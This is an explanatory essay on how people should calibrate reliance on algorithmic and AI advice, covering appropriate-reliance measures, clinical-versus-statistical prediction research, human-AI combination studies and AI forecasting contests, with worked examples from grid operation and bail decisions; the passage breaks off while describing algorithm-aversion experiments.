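# When to Trust Algorithmic Recommendations in Energy, Transport and Public Policy

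## What does it mean to rely on algorithmic advice well?

Algorithmic advice is a forecast, score, ranking, answer or proposed action that software gives to a person who can still decide otherwise. Examples include a demand forecast in a power company's control room, a risk score on a judge's desk, a route on a driver's phone, and a reply from a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents. People sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. Much of the early research aimed only at getting people to accept more of it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argued against that aim because software now advises on tasks in which it makes mistakes, and a person who accepts all its advice can never do better than the software alone.

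An operator in an electricity control room might see the load on a transmission line climbing towards its limit while an optimisation program proposes opening a breaker at a nearby substation to reroute the current. She can carry out the proposal or override it, which means departing from the algorithm's recommendation. This arrangement, in which she has the authority to do either and the instruments to check, is usually called human oversight. The line may overload if she rejects a sound proposal, but she may cause an outage herself if she accepts one based on a faulty sensor reading.

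### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the operator's attitude toward the program. She expects it to serve her purpose, although she cannot be certain that it will and stands to lose if it fails. Trustworthiness is a property of the program, and depends on how often its proposals are sound in conditions like tonight's. Reliance is the operator's behavior. If she opens the breaker because the program proposed it, she has relied on the advice, whether or not she trusts the program.

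Researchers on AI advice commonly cite Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) for the aim of matching trust to a system's capability. The idea is older, but their review developed it and still supplies the field's standard definition of trust. Lee and See argued that trust matters most when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the automation completely. An operator who could verify every proposal from first principles would not need to trust the system. Lee and See also distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately because they unwittingly violate the assumptions it depends on, from disuse, in which people reject the automation's capabilities. More trust therefore helps only to the extent that the system's capability justifies it.

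Trust and reliance often differ. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still her best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator with two minutes left to decide may follow a program she distrusts because she has no time to work out anything better. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven AI practitioners, who also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, reliance and compliance.

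In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reports of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which staff say they trust a new forecasting tool is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its forecasts, and it doesn't show that they use them well.

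Appropriate reliance means following algorithmic advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person could tell at the time. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Psychologists have named some of the habits behind these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does at least as well, while algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm.

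### First answer, advice, final answer

To find out whether advice changed a decision, an experimenter has to know what the person would have decided without it. The judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists first used to study advice between people, records this by having a participant (the judge) answer alone first. The judge then sees the advisor's answer, here produced by software, and either keeps the first answer or changes it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found a two-step or multi-step design of this sort in 20 of them.

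Schoeffer and colleagues point out two limitations of this design. In many workplaces, the case and the advice appear on the screen together, and nobody records an independent first answer. Participants who have just committed to an answer may also cling to it. Rates of reliance measured in the laboratory may therefore differ from those in a control room.

Where the answer is a number, a common measure is the weight of advice:

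weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If an operator expects an evening peak of 40 gigawatts, sees a forecast of 44 and revises her estimate to 41, she has given the forecast a weight of (41 − 40) / (44 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined if the forecast equals her original estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

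The weight measures how far she moved, not how far she should have moved. Suppose her own estimates typically miss by 2 gigawatts and the forecast by 1, and that the two errors are unrelated and not biased high or low. The weight with the smallest expected squared error is then 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. At 0.25, she misses most of the improvement the forecast could give her. Weighting the two equally would leave her typical error at about 1.1 gigawatts, slightly worse than copying the forecast.

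For yes/no decisions the experimenter can sort the cases directly. In four of the eight possible combinations, the person's first answer and the advice disagree, and these give the four outcomes that Schemmer and colleagues separate:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
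| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree. If the operator already meant to open the breaker and the program recommends opening it, her doing so doesn't show whether she relied on the program, since she would have opened it anyway. Agreement can even do harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI system's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

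Two ratios, each ranging from 0 to 1, summarise the outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those in which they began right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

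Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in 2023 on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a text classifier that was about 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and gave participants no accuracy figure. Relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. Participants therefore gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 28% of cases, almost the same rate at which they gave up a wrong answer for right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all, so the researchers were generous in concluding from the 72% figure that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. Participants' accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. Its relative AI reliance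 was 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and its self-reliance did not differ significantly.

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "over-reliance." Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they examined used an older scheme, based only on whether the advice and the final answer were right. That scheme counts people as over-reliant even if they were wrong from the start and the software only confirmed their answer, whereas Schemmer's scheme leaves them out.

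### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an algorithm face the same 100 yes/no cases. Alone, the person is right in 70 and the algorithm in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 cases, only the algorithm is right in 24, only the person is right in 14, and both are wrong in 6. If the person never changes an answer the algorithm agrees with, their final accuracy depends only on what they do in the 38 cases where the two disagree.

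| What the person does | Good corrections adopted (of 24) | Bad advice resisted (of 14) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 14 | 70 |
| Always follows | 24 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows selectively, readily | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| Follows selectively, reluctantly | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 24 | 14 | 94 |

The readier person has a relative AI reliance of 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 0.5, and gets one more case right than the algorithm. The reluctant person catches as many of the algorithm's mistakes but gets five fewer cases right than the algorithm, because refusing a good correction loses one right decision, just as accepting a bad one does, and there are more good ones to refuse. This person adopted only 12 of the 24 good corrections, and would have to resist 13 of the 14 pieces of bad advice to beat the algorithm. Human oversight of a fairly good algorithm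 can easily lower the number of right decisions, even when the overseer catches real errors.

Now suppose the person cannot tell good advice from bad and, when they disagree with the algorithm, follows its advice at random with probability p. The expected score is 56 + 24p + 14(1 − p), or 70 + 10p, which rises to a maximum of 80 when the person always follows the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a corresponding result for decisions in which the person sees the advice from the start. If the algorithm does better than chance, a person who cannot tell good advice from bad can at best match it.

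The same arithmetic shows that agreement rates are a poor measure of how well people rely on advice. The readier person's final answers match the advice in 87 cases, which include the 62 where the two agreed from the start and 25 of the disagreements. Those 25 could be all 24 good corrections and one bad one, for a score of 93, or 11 good and all 14 bad, for a score of 67. An auditor who knew only that staff followed the tool 87% of the time could not tell these people apart. The range is even wider in an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, where an algorithm is right 70% of the time, a person follows 70% of its advice, and final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

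A higher overall rate of appropriate reliance can also mislead, because people may be no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with advice that drew on several kinds of input. Explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against reading the gain as an improved ability to distinguish right advice from wrong. As in the formula above, people can score higher by following more of the advice, both right and wrong, provided that most of it is right.

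The figure of 94 assumes that the person's errors are independent of the algorithm's, but people and algorithms often work from the same records and get the same unusual cases wrong. If the algorithm were right in every case that the person got right, plus ten more, the person would be wrong whenever the algorithm was, and the ceiling would be 80. A human check can therefore add more when the person and the algorithm make different mistakes. Which tasks algorithms do better than people is a separate, empirical question.

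### A good policy and a lucky outcome

Reaching the score of 94 also requires knowing which advice is wrong, and often nobody could know. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to spot (such as a forecast that always runs low on public holidays), from random errors, which can't be spotted. If all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whichever party is right more often, which in the example is the algorithm. A person who does this will abandon a right answer for a wrong one 14 times, and the four-outcome scheme will classify each case as over-reliance, even though no better policy was available.

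Whether someone relied well on advice is a separate question from whether the decision turned out well. Suppose the program's proposals have been sound in 95 of 100 similar situations, and the operator has no sign that anything is wrong tonight. She rejects the proposal on a whim, and it later emerges that a sensor had failed. She was lucky, because a policy of rejecting such proposals would be wrong 19 times for each time it was right. If she had seen the sensor reading jump in a way the weather could not explain, the same override would have been good judgement, even if the reading had proved genuine.

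Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this idea into a measure. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A real person can fall short by following advice too often or too seldom overall (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

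Assuming that the available information reveals which answer is right, the rational decision-maker follows the advice in 24 of the 38 disagreements and gets 94 of the 100 cases right. The reluctant person followed it in 19 disagreements and got 75 cases right. Someone who followed it 19 times but chose those times perfectly would get 89 right. So of the 19 cases the reluctant person lost relative to the rational decision-maker, 5 come from following advice too seldom and 14 from following it in the wrong cases. The readier person, who followed it 25 times, lost 1 case by following too often and 12 by following in the wrong cases.

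This separation explains an apparent contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier studies. People with AI advice often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers counted errors case by case, most of the loss seemed to come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much. Both can be true of the same person. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who underrates the AI may need to see its accuracy figures, while someone who cannot tell when to follow it may need better information about each case or more reason to examine it.

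### When one error costs more than the other

The example counts every mistake as equal, and few real decisions are like that. An unnecessary switching action costs some wear and some staff time, while an overloaded line can black out a town. Suppose that a program warns of an overload, and let p be the probability that the warning is true. If the operator acts and the warning was false, she bears the cost of a false alarm, C_false. If she ignores it and it was true, she bears the cost of a miss, C_miss. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and ignoring has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

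p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are true. An operator who acts on all of them is wrong 80 times, at a cost of 80, while one who ignores them all is wrong 20 times, at a cost of 180. The second operator is right four times as often, but her errors cost more than twice as much. The derivation assumes that acting on a true warning averts the whole loss. If it averts only part, C_miss should stand for the net saving, and the threshold rises.

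The probability in the formula is the chance that this warning is true, which people easily confuse with the system's accuracy. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) recall a well-known example from breast cancer screening. The test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, about 7%, are correct. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, that is below the threshold for acting. If a miss costs more than about twelve times as much as a false alarm, the same result justifies action. These costs depend on the action, since a second scan is a much smaller step than surgery.

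A threshold for acting also works well only if the probabilities compared with it are calibrated, meaning that stated or felt confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Among warnings that carry a probability of 10%, about one in ten should prove true. If only one in fifty does, an operator who acts at 10% will send crews out for nothing far too often. The operator can check whether a program is calibrated by comparing its past warnings with their outcomes.

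Data alone cannot decide how many needless disconnections are worth one avoided blackout, or whether a hospital's supply should count for more than a factory's. These are value judgements about which outcomes matter and how much. When a program issues a yes/no alert instead of a probability, somebody has already made such judgements by choosing the threshold that triggers it. An operator who overrides the alert may fully accept the program's estimate of the risk but disagree about how bad each kind of error would be.

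Some advice consists mostly of value judgements, which leaves no correct answer against which to score the four outcomes. Raees and Papangelis point out that existing measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed right answer, whereas the output of generative AI often has none and may be worth more to one user than to another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether a region should close its coal plant five years early, the reply may contain an estimate of emissions, which later measurements can check, and a weighing of cleaner air against lost jobs. A person can rely on the estimate well or badly in the sense defined here, but accepting the weighing means adopting someone else's priorities, and no accuracy rate can show whether that was right.

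## In which tasks do algorithms advise better than people?

The worked example of one hundred cases assumed that the algorithm was right more often than the person. To test this for a real task, researchers give both the same cases and compare their answers with what later happened. Psychologists were doing this in the 1950s with simple statistical formulas, and their results still explain much of why software advises well in some tasks and badly in others.

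### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, most of them clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes predicted ranged from academic success to violence and reoffending. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

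Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later combined studies of human health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. In those 65, nearly half of the total, the case for the formula rests on its being cheaper or quicker. The review left out non-human outcomes such as horse races and the weather, so its averages don't carry over directly to power lines or traffic.

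Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a crude formula can beat experts. In one example, faculty in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 graduate students some time after admission. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with these ratings. A regression formula based on an entrance exam, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 when Dawes tested it on students whose data he had not used to set its weights. Adding up the same three measures with equal weights gave 0.48. Regression weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, and Dawes thought they needed 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights.

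The comparison with the committee is rough, because Dawes could use its scores for only 23 of the students. The formula was the best of the three predictors, but it still wasn't very good. Its correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in the ratings, so all three predictions left out most of what made a student successful in the faculty's eyes.

### Why a simple formula wins

A formula weighs the same cues the same way every time, whereas an expert who sees the same file twice will often reach two different conclusions. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a personality test, then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. Each formula contained only that clinician's own habits, yet 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman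 and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgements contain enough random variation, or noise, to make them much less accurate.

A little arithmetic shows why the imitation can beat the original. Treat each judgement as the sum of the rule an expert usually follows and some noise that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then

accuracy of the expert = accuracy of the rule × consistency of the expert

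Accuracy is the correlation with the outcome, and consistency is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the rule. If the rule's accuracy is 0.40 and the expert's consistency is 0.8, the expert's accuracy is 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. A formula that applies the rule without the noise has an accuracy of 0.40. The calculation of the expert's accuracy no longer holds if some of the apparent noise is knowledge, such as something the expert noticed in the patient's manner that no test score recorded. An expert with enough such knowledge will be more accurate than the formula.

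Experts seem to have rarely predicted better than formulas built to imitate their judgments. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, against 72% for the formulas. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas outperformed the loan officers they imitated.

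Experts are still needed. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression formula that combined the features the doctors had coded did.

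Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add that algorithms succeed partly because they avoid the errors people make when they misremember, miscalculate or mistype. They also acknowledge that people do better in some important cases.

### When experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experts who judge well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents,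 they found that the nurses were using real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

People can develop this kind of skill only if the environment offers valid cues and they get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Stock prices lack such cues, because any public information that could predict a price would already have moved it. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

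Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they have this skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about them. Skill also varies by task within a profession. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well, so it makes little sense to ask whether auditors in general are better than software.

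Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms have a clear advantage over people in environments where cues are either weak or almost perfect.

| How well cues predict the outcome | Experienced people | Algorithms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | No real skill, often high confidence | No reliable skill either | Long-range political forecasts, prices of single stocks |
| Weakly | Miss faint patterns and apply them unevenly | Often wrong, but less often than people | Loan defaults, job turnover |
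| Fairly well, with good feedback | Can develop real skill | Depend on whether anyone has recorded the cues | Firefighting, nursing newborns |
| Almost perfectly | Good, with occasional lapses of attention | Reliable, without the lapses | Automatic trains in airports |

### What to look for in a task

Algorithms also need favourable conditions. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building an algorithm include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Together with their account of how people learn, these requirements suggest what to ask about any task before trusting software with it.

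The relation between the cues and the outcome has to be stable. A model of evening electricity demand may have learned from ten years of data that cold weather raises demand by a certain amount. If a third of households then replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, equally cold weather will raise demand by much more. The model will underestimate demand, and nobody could have predicted the size of the error from those ten years of data.

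Feedback should be quick and unbiased. Someone who receives tomorrow's demand forecast can check it the day after, and will know within a few months whether the forecasts tend to be too high. No one can check a forecast for 2050 that soon. Feedback is biased when the advice helps cause the result that seems to confirm it, as the typhoid doctor's predictions did. If software sends food inspectors mostly to restaurants in one district, they will find most of their violations there, whether or not its kitchens are dirtier.

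The goal must also be measurable. Dawes remarked that a graduate school would ideally predict its applicants' fulfilment over a whole career, which nobody could assess for another 20 years. In such cases, software learns to predict a substitute, such as grades or faculty ratings. Even accurate predictions lead to good advice only to the extent that the substitute tracks what people want, and choosing the substitute is partly a value judgement.

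For an algorithm to advise well, the case should resemble the ones it learned from. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who face a blaze in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Neither a commander with years of experience in house fires nor a model trained on them would be prepared for that. A system's overall accuracy tells us little about how it handles such cases, because rare cases hardly affect the average. A good expert may notice that the situation is strange, but software can give it an ordinary-looking score unless its designers have built in a warning.

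Finally, it helps if people can easily check the answer. A word puzzle asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it, but everyone who hears "sky" can see that it is right. Route planning is often similar, since a dispatcher can add up the kilometres in a new delivery plan and compare them with yesterday's. Easy checking reduces the harm from an algorithm's mistakes, though it doesn't make the algorithm more accurate, so advice from a fairly unreliable system may still be worth having. A prediction that a prisoner will reoffend within ten years can't be checked at the time of the decision, so trust in it has to rest entirely on the system's record.

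### Tomorrow's weather and a child's future

Weather forecasting has nearly all of these features. Conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere. Machine-learned models use decades of past weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, then repeat that step to forecast several days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such a model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025. The first version of its model improved forecasts of cyclone tracks but was worse than the existing model at forecasting cyclone intensity.

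In weather forecasting, the physical laws don't change, measurements arrive around the clock, and every forecast can be checked within days. Even so, skill varies with the quantity being forecast, so it helps to ask for a track record on that specific quantity. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

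The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction in much less favourable conditions. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave research teams almost 13,000 variables on several thousand American children and their families, collected between each child's birth and the age of nine. The teams used this data to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

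The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark, a simple model with four variables, did almost as well.

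These results come from the methods of 2020, and newer ones might predict slightly better. But the teams used many different techniques and tended to make errors on the same children, which suggests that the difficulty lay more in the data and the unpredictability of children's lives than in the choice of algorithm. What happens to a family over six years depends on illnesses, new partners, employers and luck, which an earlier survey can't record. The challenge did not include social workers or teachers, so it provides no evidence that people would predict better. Its results are a reason to doubt precise predictions about an individual child's life, whether they come from a person or an algorithm.

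### The outcomes nobody sees

Comparing an algorithm with past human decisions is harder when those decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and bail is the classic example. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant misses the court date, but not whether a jailed defendant would have missed it.

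Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released miss their court date. An algorithm proposes jailing 100 of the released defendants, 40 of whom missed court, and freeing 100 of the jailed defendants instead. The files of these 100 resemble those of released defendants who missed court only 10% of the time. If they behave the same way, the swap replaces 40 missed dates with 10, and the total falls from 105 to 75. But the judges may have jailed them for reasons not recorded in their files, such as a remark in the courtroom about leaving town. If 40% of them would have missed court, the swap gains nothing, and the algorithm appeared better only because the files left out what the judges knew.

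Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with data from New York City. They made use of the fact that judges get cases largely by chance, yet some release many more people than others. They started with the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges had. In a broader simulation, which had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, the researchers calculated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates.

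These figures describe a simulated algorithm that decides alone. They don't show what happens when a judge receives a score and can ignore it. Other fields also lack outcomes for the people who were rejected. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and Dawes's Oregon data contain no ratings of the students the committee rejected.

### Does adding a person help?

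If people and algorithms each have information the other lacks, a combination ought to outperform both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea on 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To pool experiments with different scales, the researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

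People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This second comparison is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether people or AI will do better. If it does know, the result suggests that it would often do best to let the better one decide alone, at least if it cares only about what the experimenters measured.

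The average loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, combining people and software produced an average gain (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results this was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person making something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the software, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the software each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

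It mattered even more who was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks shows the pattern clearly:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

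The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The participants who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlapped with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The estimates may therefore change,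 but there is no sign in them that people with generative AI now match the better of the two. Results in both reviews varied so widely that neither average can be used to predict what will happen in a particular office or control room.

The newer analysis points to a possible remedy. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, much as Dawes's doctors coded the biopsies and the formula combined their codings. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, with a positive but statistically uncertain result. The newer finding is a correlation across very different experiments, so controlled trials are needed to show whether dividing the work causes the improvement.

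### When an override adds information

Where nobody has divided the work, whether a person's overrides help depends on how they relate to the algorithm's errors. Let u be the amount by which the true figure exceeds a forecast, and d the amount a person adds to the forecast. If both average zero, the expected squared error changes from E[u²] to

E[(u − d)²] = E[u²] − 2E[ud] + E[d²]

The last term is the price of making adjustments at all, and the person pays it even if they are pure guesswork. The middle term is the benefit, which appears only if the adjustments tend to go in the direction of the forecast's error. The change is an improvement when

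correlation of u and d > typical size of d / (2 × typical size of u)

Suppose a demand forecast typically misses by 2 gigawatts and an operator typically adjusts it by 1. Her adjustments improve the forecast only if their correlation with its errors exceeds 0.25. If they are unrelated to the errors, the typical miss grows from 2 gigawatts to about 2.24. If the correlation is 0.6, the miss shrinks to about 1.6. Doubling the size of her adjustments would raise the required correlation to 0.5, so larger adjustments require better information.

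Good information usually means a fact that the software did not have. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a grid operator has good information when a steelworks calls to say that it will shut down tomorrow. But if she raises a forecast because the evening will be cold, and the model has already accounted for the temperature, she counts the cold twice and adds noise. Adjustments that reflect last week's embarrassing miss, or a general feeling that the number looks low, also add noise.

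People can contribute a great deal when their knowledge differs from the AI's. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two agents and chose a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer when neither the people nor the agents had started with it.

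The question writers looked for questions on which human and machine strengths would complement each other, so the experiment is a favourable test. When people and AI disagreed, the agents' confidence scores were still hardly better than chance at showing who was right, so the players had to rely on their own knowledge of the subject. Many of the agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

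### Why a list of safe subjects dates quickly

Lists of the subjects in which to trust AI and those in which to trust people can quickly go out of date. Until recently, people were better at forecasting world events. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, reported that people still outperformed AI models and projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, as Hindustan Times reported.

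One man in Texas built the tournament's winning system, and he estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that the best language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions. Its author, a forecaster, had argued a year earlier that they could not compete. He has an interest because he works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, since the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best.

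This success has more to do with the features of the task than with its subject. Contestants in the cup answered questions such as whether an American state would restrict the building of data centres, or how much a barrel of oil would cost. All the questions had clear answers within about four months. Developers can also test a system on past events, which provides feedback that no human forecaster could get. They give the system only the information available before the event, score its forecast, change its instructions and run it again, as often as they like.

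There is less evidence for tasks that lack those features. Kahneman and Klein's example of an almost unpredictable environment was long-term political forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. A four-month contest can't show whether AI does any better over ten years. One forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the same newspaper that he thought human judgement still had an advantage over such periods, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

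Governments often need conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if they adopt a policy with what will happen if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Part of the difficulty will remain however capable the systems become, because a government sees only the result of the choice it made, just as a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Even a system that has won a forecasting cup therefore needs separate evidence that it can be trusted to predict the effects of a new fuel tax.

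## Why do people accept algorithmic advice in some tasks and reject it in others?

Few people who receive algorithmic advice have seen a study comparing its accuracy with their own, so they judge it by the mistakes they have watched it make, how good they think they are at the task, and whether the task seems suited to a machine. Two well-known sets of experiments have results that seem to conflict. In one, people rejected a forecasting model that was more accurate than they were. In the other, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

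### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants read real former students' application details, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each student had ranked in the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

The researchers varied what people saw beforehand. Some made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results, some saw only the model's predictions and the true results, and some did both. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

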